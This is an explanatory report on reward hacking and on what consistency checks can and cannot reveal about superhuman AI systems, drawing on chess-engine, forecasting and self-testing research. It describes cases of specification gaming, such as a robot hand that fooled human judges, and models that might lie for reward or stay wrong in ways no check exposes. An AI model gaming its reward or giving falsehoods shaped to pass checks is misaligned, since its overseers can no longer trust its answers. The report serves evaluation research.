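# Reward hacking and consistent errors in superhuman AI: what consistency checks catch and miss

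## Two ways an answer can be wrong without looking wrong

A consistency check can find mistakes in an AI system's answers even when the tester doesn't know the right answers. The tester asks the system several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be true. Reward hacking occurs when a system in training learns to earn its score without doing the task its designers intended. This may teach the system mistakes that agree with one another, which a consistency check would miss.

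### Answers that nobody can mark

Marking an answer means comparing it with the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone knows it. When a system is better than people at a task, a human marker is more likely to be wrong than the system is. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as the standard case. A chess engine's overall strength is easy to measure because anyone can see who won a game. But when the engine rates a position as winning, no human plays well enough to overrule it, so its individual mistakes are hard to find.

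In other tasks the truth is missing for other reasons. Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, which is too late for whoever had to act on it. A judge who jails a suspect never learns whether that suspect would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues used forecasting as a stand-in for superhuman tasks because the language models of 2023 (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) probably forecast worse than people did. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent forecasting systems built on language models as competitive with human experts.

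We can still compare the answers with each other. A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related inputs satisfy a rule that the correct answers must satisfy. A set of answers that breaks the rule is a violation, and at least one of those answers must be wrong. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and we can check this without judging how good the team is. But as Fluri and colleagues put it, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs", so answers that pass the check can still be wrong.

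### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

The people who train such systems are also short of right answers. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs a score for every attempt. When designers cannot score what they want, they score something that usually goes along with it, called a proxy objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. Learning programs succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for success alone. Researchers therefore tend to reward the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there.

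Dharna and colleagues argue that such proxies are often unavoidable because the true goal is too rare to learn from or too hard to write down. When a task is beyond human ability, there is also the problem that nobody can recognise a right answer on sight, so trainers fall back on what they can judge, such as whether an answer looks right to them, which is also a proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and picked the clip that came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding it.

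In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is now the usual definition. In their example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. This report uses "reward hacking" to mean specification gaming that exploits a reward or score used to train or grade the model. Many researchers, including Dharna and colleagues, treat the two terms as synonyms.

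Reward hacking also has formal definitions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) says it occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Across all possible policies (ways of behaving, including those that choose partly at random), this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning the same whatever the system does. This result establishes that hacking is possible, but not how often training finds the bad policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. That threshold is clear, but applying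 it requires measuring the true reward. The looser definition is more usable for answers that nobody can mark.

### Asking again and asking around

When nobody knows that a system's answer is wrong, a tester can still run two easy tests: ask the same question again, or ask related questions and apply a rule to the replies. Each test can miss a different kind of error, and the two kinds are easy to confuse because ordinary English calls both "consistent". A repeatable error is the same wrong answer each time the same question is asked. A rule-consistent error is a wrong answer that satisfies every consistency check applied to it and to related answers. The second definition depends on which checks are applied, so an error that was rule-consistent may violate a check added later.

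The existing vocabulary doesn't help, because "confabulation" has been used for nearly opposite kinds of error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. The researchers distinguish these errors from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, reasons badly in a systematic way, or lies "in pursuit of a reward". Their detector samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures the spread, and they say it does not help with systematic errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a confabulation is an answer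 that stays wrong under every rewording of the question.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Related answers break a rule | Related answers fit every rule tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wrong answer each time** | A deterministic chess engine values a position and its mirror image differently | A model with a fixed false belief about oven temperatures applies it in recipes, code and estimates |
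| **Different answer each time** | A forecaster's probabilities jump from run to run and do not add up | A model playing twenty questions names a new object at each retry, and each object fits all its earlier replies |

Fluri and colleagues ran the chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, without randomness, so a second run on the same position would repeat the misjudgement.

The scattering forecaster comes from *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026). Fezzi asked four current language models whether cancer drug trials would run to completion, then repeated the question five more times for 150 of the trials. Most of the models' answers moved by about 2 percentage points between runs, but those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the repeated trials. Fezzi was not testing whether the forecasts obeyed the rules of probability, but scatter that large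 must break them. If a forecaster flips at random between 0 and 100 and is asked separately whether a trial will finish and whether it will stop early, its two answers add up to 0 or 200 instead of 100 about half the time. Smaller scatter causes smaller violations. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) notes that a forecaster's long-run averages can obey the rules of probability while averages of a limited number of samples generally do not.

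Real forecasters do not fit neatly into one row of the table. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, violations fell by 42% for probabilities that should sum to one and by 53% for probabilities that should rise or fall in order. Averaging ten independent runs divides random scatter by about three, so violations should have fallen by two-thirds or more if scatter were the only cause. A good part of the violations therefore repeats from run to run. The repeating share was apparently larger in 2023, when Fluri and colleagues asked their models the same question several times and attributed less than 20% of the strong violations in a rewording test to randomness. The two studies used different models and tested different rules, so their results do not establish a trend.

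In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately implanted false beliefs in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents about a world in which a given falsehood is true. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, write safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks asked about the temperature directly, but the model still relied on the false figure. It also kept most of the implanted beliefs through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out the contradictions they led to.

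Not all the implanted beliefs were rule-consistent. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A check that compared the two replies would find a violation. A false belief seems to stay rule-consistent only if it does not conflict too strongly with the rest of what the model has learned. The experiment shows that errors can both repeat and fit together, but it does not show whether reward hacking produces such errors, because the beliefs were implanted through documents, with no reward involved.

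*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the twenty-questions case. A person asks a model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates that last response, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The model never settled on an object during the questioning, so its account of what it was "thinking of" is false each time, but no single conversation contains the evidence to show this.

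Giving different answers to the same question could also be counted as a rule violation, and Fluri and colleagues call it self-inconsistency. It is treated separately here because different checks catch it. Repeated sampling exposes scatter and averaging reduces it, but neither helps with an error that repeats. Rules that link related questions expose contradictions, whether or not they repeat. Neither repeated sampling nor these rules catch the oven belief.

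### The claim and what it assumes

Reward hacking looks like a natural source of that last kind of error. The claim to be tested is that optimising a flawed objective produces wrong answers that repeat and fit the rules, so consistency checks miss them.

The reasoning is that a flaw in a reward stays fixed during training. If the grader gives credit for a particular wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely until the model gives it every time. Contradictions, on this view, are mostly lapses of execution, which become rarer as models improve, leaving the errors caused by the objective itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) state this worry in statistical terms in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide a model's error into variance (scatter between attempts) and bias (a stable tendency), and call the share due to variance error-incoherence. They then divide bias into the model's departure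 from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, its own departure would come to dominate as the other parts of the error shrink towards zero with growing capability. Their experiments do not test this conjecture, because they saw no meaningful misspecification in the tasks they measured.

The claim needs three things to be true, and any of them could fail separately.

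1. **Training on a flawed reward makes errors repeatable.** Farquhar and colleagues place lying for reward among the consistent errors, but as a matter of classification; they did not measure it. A flaw may also reward a property of answers and leave their content open. If a grader favours a confident tone, a model can learn to be confident every time and still invent a different falsehood on each attempt. The tone repeats and the answer does not.

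2. **The repeatable errors satisfy the rules that somebody tests.** The chess engine is enough to show that this does not follow from the first assumption. The robot hand is a more telling case, because there the error did come from the reward. It looked right from the one camera the judges had, and a view from the side would have contradicted it. (The researchers' remedy was to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge.) A reward hack needs only as much coherence as the grading demands. If the grader scores each answer alone, nothing in the reward pushes the answers towards agreement with one another.

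3. **Capability makes such errors more common.** Krakovna and colleagues expected specification gaming to become a harder problem as systems improve, since a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. They were extrapolating from a list of about 60 examples and had no measured trend. "More common" is also ambiguous. A stronger system could make fewer errors of every kind while those that repeat and fit the rules become a larger share of what is left. The share determines how much reassurance a clean consistency check can give about the errors that remain, and the total determines how often a user who relies on it will be misled. Nor would a rise in either be enough to implicate the reward, because a misconception in the training data can produce the same pattern.

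## How a consistency check finds a mistake without the right answer

Fluri and colleagues write the rule behind a consistency check as two conditions: P applies to the questions and Q to the answers. If the questions x₁, x₂, … satisfy P, then their true answers must satisfy Q. A model f is consistent with the rule if its own answers satisfy Q whenever the questions satisfy P:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

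In the World Cup example, P is the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, and Q is the requirement that its probability of winning be no higher than its probability of surviving the group stage.

A violation doesn't show which of the answers is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, since every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The obvious repair is to move both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecaster's answer to the 1% question was already right, and the repair makes it worse.

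The size of a violation sets a minimum for the size of the mistake. Suppose two evaluations should be equal but differ by 0.6. Wherever the true value lies, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more. The violation doesn't set a maximum, because two evaluations can agree closely and both be far from the truth.

### Sound but incomplete

A test is sound if every problem it reports is real, and complete if it reports every problem there is. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, so they mainly used rules that hold without exception and accepted that they would find fewer mistakes.

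Even a strict rule can produce a false alarm if the questions don't satisfy P. To test whether wording affects forecasts, Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite questions and then removed bad rewrites by hand. They acknowledge they may have missed some, and one of their published examples seems to be one. The original question is whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, but one rewrite changes this to "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so a perfect forecaster could give the rewrite a higher probability.

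The framework also cannot handle forecasts that influence the events they predict. If a forecast of a bank run helps start one, the true answer depends on the model's forecast.

One counterexample can show that a model is inconsistent, but to show that it is consistent, a tester would have to check every possible set of questions, which is infeasible for most rules.

### An idea from software testing

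Programmers face the same difficulty when they test software without a reliable source (an "oracle") for the correct output. They call this the oracle problem. In a 1998 technical report, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, in which the tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks how the outputs relate to each other. *MTGP* (2023) illustrates this with Google Scholar, where one search returned 246,000 results and the same search with an added filter returned 6,650. Nobody knows the correct number for either search, but adding a filter should never increase it.

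*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) gives a formal definition close to the one above. It defines a metamorphic relation as a relation among several inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct on those inputs. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, but they apply it in a different setting. Earlier testers mostly lacked right answers because they were difficult to obtain, whereas Fluri and colleagues wanted a method for problems where no human could supply the right answer.

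### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero, the engine the researchers tested most, evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations. Each position it examines is a node, and searching more nodes makes it stronger but slower. Its evaluation ranges from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move will win). They used 400 nodes by default and applied four rules.

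- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result, so the evaluations before and after should match.
- **Mirrored position.** Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White should make no difference to the player whose turn it is.
- **Rotated or reflected board.** Without pawns or castling, no direction on the board is special, so turning or flipping it changes nothing.
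- **Recommended move.** An evaluation already assumes the best play, so it should hardly change when the engine's own favourite move is played.

The rotated-board check used 200,000 generated positions without pawns. It covered seven rotations and reflections of each position and recorded the largest difference. The other three checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games.

| Check | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
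|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0 |

Small violations are common, but large ones are very rare. In about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions, the difference exceeded 0.5, a quarter of the scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Both estimates could be correct if Black had a better move, but then the recommendation was a mistake.

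A chess player discussing the study online doubted that Leela was superhuman at the study's settings. In one of the published examples, the player's own copy of Leela took a few seconds and about 12,000 nodes to find the winning move in both the original and the mirrored position. One of the researchers replied that an outside test had rated a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. No human has reached 2,900. The researcher added that some Leela contributors thought new versions were probably superhuman at 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the player conceded that Leela was almost certainly superhuman from a few hundred nodes up to 1,600, though probably not at a single node, which the study had included for comparison.

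The player also observed that a few more seconds of search removed the contradiction, which fits what Fluri and colleagues measured. When they gave Leela eight times as much search (3,200 nodes), violations of the recommended-move rule became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. Differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% of positions to 6.5%, and those above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. The decline follows a fairly steady power law. If it continued, making violations ten times rarer would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

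Stockfish, another top engine, also broke all four rules. The researchers tuned two versions of it to play about as well as Leela. One evaluates positions with a neural network, and the other uses a hand-written formula and needs to search about 50 times as many nodes to play as well. The hand-written version was more consistent on mirrored positions: 1.4% of its evaluations differed by more than 0.25, compared with 4.7% for the neural network version. This advantage disappeared when the researchers cut its search to the same number of nodes. So engines of similar strength can differ a good deal in consistency, and the amount of search seems to explain much of the difference.

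Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, are more sceptical that such violations reveal bugs. They repeated an earlier study that had reported many violations in Stockfish when it searched only ten half-moves ahead, on a set that included randomly generated positions, and found the same violations. But Stockfish was much more consistent on positions from real games and with deeper search, and for each position they found a depth beyond which the differences vanished. They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves, and concluded that this results from how engines search and is not a bug.

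That verdict is reasonable for a programmer looking for something to fix, but less comforting for someone who relies on the evaluation. In a position from a game played by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish searched 20 half-moves ahead and put White's advantage at 0.66 pawns, a slight edge. With the colours exchanged, it put the same side's advantage at 2.17 pawns, a decisive one. Whatever the cause, at least one of the numbers the user saw at that depth was wrong.

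### Searching for the worst cases

Sampling positions at random is an inefficient way to find severe violations, so Fluri and colleagues also searched with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and favours those whose evaluations change most when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between the chosen boards, makes small random changes, and repeats this for up to 20 generations.

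The test on Leela, run at 1,600 nodes, covered 50,000 positions with each method. The genetic search found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, and random sampling found them in 0.01%. The paper's figure of up to nine times more failures comes from this comparison of roughly 45 positions with 5, so the ratio is imprecise. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The genetic search found fewer small violations, with differences above 0.05 in about 9% of its positions, compared with 15% for random sampling. Its results show how bad the engine's mistakes can get, but not how often an ordinary player would encounter one.

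A tester who can see inside the model can search more directly for inconsistencies and find ones that random testing misses. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in a case, rewording one fact at a time. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only if it had already been close to 50%. When they picked the fact the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

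### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

Chess has exact symmetries, while the consistency rules for forecasts come from probability and from facts about the world, such as that the 100-metre world record can only get faster. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions in 1,220 variants, asked each one several times, and took the median answer. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

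The negation check asks for the probability that something will happen and, separately, for the probability that it won't. The two should add up to 1, so the violation score is

ε = |f(q₁) + f(q₂) − 1|

One pair of questions asks whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and whether they will hold half or fewer. If a model answered 15% and 60%, the probabilities would sum to 0.75 instead of 1, giving a score of 0.25, a strong violation. At least one answer would therefore be off by 12.5 percentage points or more.

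Bayes' rule links four questions. One set in the study asked for the probability that the Republicans would win the 2024 presidential election (A), the probability that they would win the popular vote (B), and the probability of each given the other. Multiplying P(A) by P(B given A) gives the probability that both happen, and so does multiplying P(B) by P(A given B). The two products should therefore be equal, and the score is

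ε = |P(A) × P(B given A) − P(B) × P(A given B)|^½

Suppose a model answers 50% for A, 40% for B, 60% for B given A, and 95% for A given B. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, but together they give two different probabilities for A and B both happening: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The square root of the difference is 0.28, which is again a strong violation.

Another check compared the answers to four wordings of the same question. The score was the difference between the highest and lowest answers. A further check compared forecasts for successive years of quantities that can move in only one direction.

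| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on everything except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing failures even if models improve drastically. But the scoring explains part of the difference. Because the Bayes' rule score takes a square root, two products only 4 percentage points apart reach the threshold, while a negation pair has to be off by 20. Some of GPT-3.5's failures also came from basic mistakes, such as overlooking the word "not" or reasoning correctly and then reporting the probability of the opposite event. A violation proves that something went wrong, but the model may have misread the question rather than misjudged the answer.

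The legal experiment used the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, the researchers wrote ten altered records, five milder and five more serious, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail, with yes, no and undecided as the possible answers. A more serious record should never improve a suspect's chances. The answers violated this requirement in 78 cases (5%), but most of these involved a change to or from "undecided", and only ten were switches between yes and no. The researchers think the rate was low because each record contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to follow a simple rule. They add that decisions made by a simple rule may still be legally wrong.

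### What current models still get wrong

The language models in those experiments are long out of date, and many current ones rarely break the simplest rules. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on short puzzles that contained all the evidence needed. When the models gave probabilities for a full set of alternatives, which should add up to 1, the median error in the total was at most 2 percentage points for every model. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

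The same two Claude models failed about 30% of the time on another *OptimismBench* rule, which requires a probability to keep moving in one direction as a stated cause gets larger. Unlike a law of probability, this rule has exceptions, because some real effects weaken at high doses, so some of those failures may not be mistakes.

Potash found clearer errors with a harder rule, the law of total probability. In one puzzle, several sources of unknown reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. A model can estimate the chance of closure directly, or calculate it from three other estimates: the chance that one source, a newspaper, is careful, the chance of closure if it is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. With correct answers, both methods give the same result: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so the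 model could not adjust one to fit another. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two results differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. On the hardest group of puzzles, which described probabilities only in words, the average difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 was equivalent to 15 to 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

Even the simple rules become useful again on real forecasting questions. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it about events and their opposites in separate queries. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the average squared deviation from that total was 0.047. This corresponds to a typical miss of about 22 points, though a minority of very large misses may account for much of it. Bad questions are unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers examined 150 groups of related questions by hand and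 found no faulty ones. A more likely reason is that the model searches the web separately for each query, so its forecasts for an event and its opposite can start from different facts, which could not happen with Potash's puzzles.

The result also depends on how the tester obtains the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested negation on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. When the model stated its probability, the average miss was 12 points. When the researchers took the probability from how likely the model was to start its answer with one word or another, the miss was 29 points in the opposite direction.

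Checking one rule at a time can overlook contradictions that involve many answers at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore tested whole sets of forecasts with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. The theorem treats each stated probability as the price of a bet. A bettor can combine these bets to guarantee a profit whenever the probabilities contradict each other, and only then. In one of their examples, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return the next day would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance for the range next to it, and an 81.67% chance for the two ranges together. Buying the two separate bets and selling the combined one in equal amounts guarantees a profit of 1.1% of the total stake. The largest profit that can be guaranteed this way is also a minimum error, because at least one of the probabilities must be wrong by that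 much or more.

Across fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions linked two shares or several days, and when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's gut feeling was about 70%. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and its contradictions came mostly from repeatable errors, so repeated sampling would have exposed few of them.

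Language models, which are far weaker at chess than engines, also do badly on the chess checks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated. The most consistent model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, and 818 answers reported extra kings that were not there. So they had misread the text describing the board, much as GPT-3.5 had missed the word "not". Five of the six ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that use it.

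### Rarer violations and false negatives

Fluri and colleagues expected violations to become so rare in stronger models that only a directed search would find them. When they presented the work online, they said GPT-4 contradicted itself because its knowledge and reasoning were poor, and almost certainly not because it was hiding anything. As those weaknesses disappear, they argued, a contradiction becomes a better sign that a model is lying. This argument assumes, plausibly, that deliberate falsehoods are harder to keep consistent than honest answers, but they did not test that assumption.

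Potash's puzzles give better evidence that violations are a sign of ordinary error, because their right answers can be calculated. In all seven models, larger violations went with larger errors. When a model's two routes disagreed strongly, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they agreed, depending on the model. Some of this link is inevitable, because two routes can't disagree unless at least one is wrong. It is still unclear whether violations become a better sign of error as models improve. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, had the lowest ratio, but it had only two strong disagreements in 130 comparisons.

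As violations become rarer, a test that finds none becomes harder to interpret. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing such checks "should never be interpreted as a safety guarantee". A model may pass because nobody tried the questions on which it contradicts itself, as with the randomly chosen facts in the human rights cases, and a better search can find those questions. It may also pass because its wrong answers satisfy the rule, and no search using that rule will expose them.

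## What passing a consistency check proves

Forecasts can be very wrong while obeying every rule of probability. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts whether a ceasefire will last until June and whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in June. Together, the two questions have four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | True probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire lasts, oil above $100 | 4% | 30% |
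| Ceasefire lasts, oil at $100 or less | 76% | 10% |
| Ceasefire fails, oil above $100 | 6% | 20% |
| Ceasefire fails, oil at $100 or less | 14% | 40% |

The forecaster puts the ceasefire's chance of lasting at 40% (30 + 10), when the true figure is 80%. It puts the chance of oil above $100 at 50%, when the true figure is 10%. It also gets the connection between the two events backwards. In truth, oil is less likely to pass $100 if the ceasefire lasts (5%) than if it fails (30%), but the forecaster puts these chances at 75% and 33%.

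The forecaster's answers pass the usual checks. For negation, it gives the ceasefire a 40% chance of lasting and a 60% chance of failing, which add up to 100%. For monotonicity, the forecasts rise as the events get broader, from 30% for both events to 40% for a lasting ceasefire and 60% for at least one of the two. For Bayes' rule, both ways of calculating the probability of both events give the same result, since 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 and 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30.

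Adding more rules of probability would not help. Any four numbers that are at least zero and sum to 1 are valid probabilities for four outcomes, so they satisfy all the other rules too. The forecasts also pass de Finetti's betting test, because no combination of bets at these prices guarantees a profit. A bettor who knew the true probabilities could pay 40 cents for a ceasefire bet worth 80 cents on average, but the test does not use such knowledge of the world.

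Even learning one true answer would leave most of the forecast unchecked. The forecaster is free to choose three of the four numbers, and the last must bring the total to 1. If a tester learned that the true chance of expensive oil was 10%, this would expose one wrong answer and leave two numbers open. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible outcomes, which leaves 1,023 numbers open. A forecast can therefore obey the laws of probability and still be wrong in an enormous number of ways.

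### The linearity test

Arithmetic has stricter rules. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used them to test programs that do calculations, in work that Warmbrand (2003) summarises in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. They did not want to compare a program with a second program for the same task, because whoever wrote the second might have made the same mistake. Instead they used the program's own answers. A function f is linear if

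f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all x and y. The linearity test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two answers add up to the last. It repeats this many times.

Suppose a program should compute 3x modulo 7, which is the remainder when 3x is divided by 7, but computes 5x modulo 7 instead.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
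| Correct answer (3x) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Program's answer (5x) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The program is wrong on every input except 0, but it always passes the linearity test. For example, its answers for 2 and 4 are 3 and 6, which add up to 9, or 2 modulo 7, and its answer for 2 + 4 = 6 is also 2. The same holds for all 49 pairs of inputs, because 5x + 5y always equals 5(x + y).

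Checking one known value is enough to show that the program is wrong. The answer for 1 should be 3, and the program gives 5. One value is enough because the rule determines every other answer from f(1), with f(2) = f(1) + f(1), f(3) = f(2) + f(1), and so on. There are 823,543 ways to assign one of seven answers to each of seven inputs, and only seven of them pass the linearity test, one for each possible value of f(1).

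Such a known value is an anchor, and it is useful only if the functions that satisfy the rule give different answers at that input. Checking f(0) would have ruled out none of the seven linear functions, since they all give 0 there.

Testers can also easily choose a rule that more functions can pass than they intended. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) discusses a natural extension of the linearity test that adds more than two numbers at a time. Every linear function passes, but for some combinations of group size and number of terms, so does a linear function plus a constant. This happens with eight terms for numbers modulo 7. The function 3x + 2 is not linear, and no linear function agrees with it on more than one of the seven inputs. But adding eight of its answers adds eight 2s, which make 16, or 2 modulo 7. The function's answer for the sum contains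 the same constant, so it passes. Here f(0) is a useful anchor, because it should be 0 and this function gives 2.

### Anchors in self-testing programs

*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) describes two algorithms for testing programs that multiply whole numbers by a constant. The algorithms differ almost only in their anchor. One checks that the program multiplies by a particular constant b. A computer can work out b × 2ⁿ without multiplying, by writing b in binary and putting n zeros at the end. The tester picks a random x and checks that the program's answers for x and 2ⁿ − x add up to this known value, then runs further linearity tests on random inputs.

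The other algorithm checks only that the program multiplies by *some* constant. It runs the program on 2ⁿ and uses the output in place of the known value. A program that multiplies by 5 instead of 3 passes this version but fails the one that uses the known value, although both have the program do much the same calculations.

With the anchor, a pass is strong evidence that the program is right on most inputs. Devadas and Rubinfeld calculate that about 1,300 rounds give at least a 3/4 chance of catching any program that is wrong on an eighth or more of its inputs. Repeating the test raises that chance. The number of rounds needed doesn't depend on how large the numbers are, so a tester can learn a lot about billions of answers by checking a few thousand.

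But a program might give the right answer at the anchor and almost nowhere else. For example, a program that works modulo a very large prime might compute 5x everywhere except at x = 1, where it correctly gives 3. It passes the anchor test, and it almost always passes the linearity test because that test rarely picks 1. The method that Warmbrand describes therefore includes a neighbour test, which picks a random z and checks that the answer for z + 1 exceeds the answer for z by the known value of f(1). This compares the anchor with the program's behaviour across all its inputs. The faulty program almost always fails, because its answers for z and z + 1 usually differ by 5 instead of 3.

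For modular multiplication, the published settings require roughly 6,900 rounds of the linearity test and 190 of the neighbour test. These rounds give 99% confidence of catching a program that fails on at least one input in 16.

A self-corrector can also use a program that passes to correct the program's remaining mistakes. To find f(x), it chooses a random x₁, adds the program's answers for x₁ and x − x₁, repeats this with a fresh x₁ each time, and takes the most common total. If the program is wrong on a fifth of its inputs, each total has at least a 3/5 chance of being right, so the most common total is almost certainly right after enough repetitions. This works even for an x that the program always gets wrong. Without the anchor, the same procedure gives false confidence. For the program that computes 5x, every repetition gives the same wrong total.

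Anchors lose much of their value if a model may have memorised them, and test questions often end up in language models' training data. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn when the developer may have trained on the whole test set. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers to those questions can make an accurate estimate only when a small number of inputs accounts for most of what users will ask. The proof compares a model that is always right with one that is right only on the test questions. The evaluator sees the same results from both.

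Talwar then allows the evaluator to ask new questions whose answers nobody has supplied. Self-correctors make this useful for some classes of function by using a rule that connects the new questions to ones with known answers. But the evaluator must already know that the true answers obey such a rule, as they do in multiplication. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rule. For example, nobody can work out the price of oil in June by adding the answers to two easier questions. The guarantee therefore applies less to forecasting or medicine than to arithmetic, because the evaluator can infer much less from each known answer.

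### How much a pass should raise confidence

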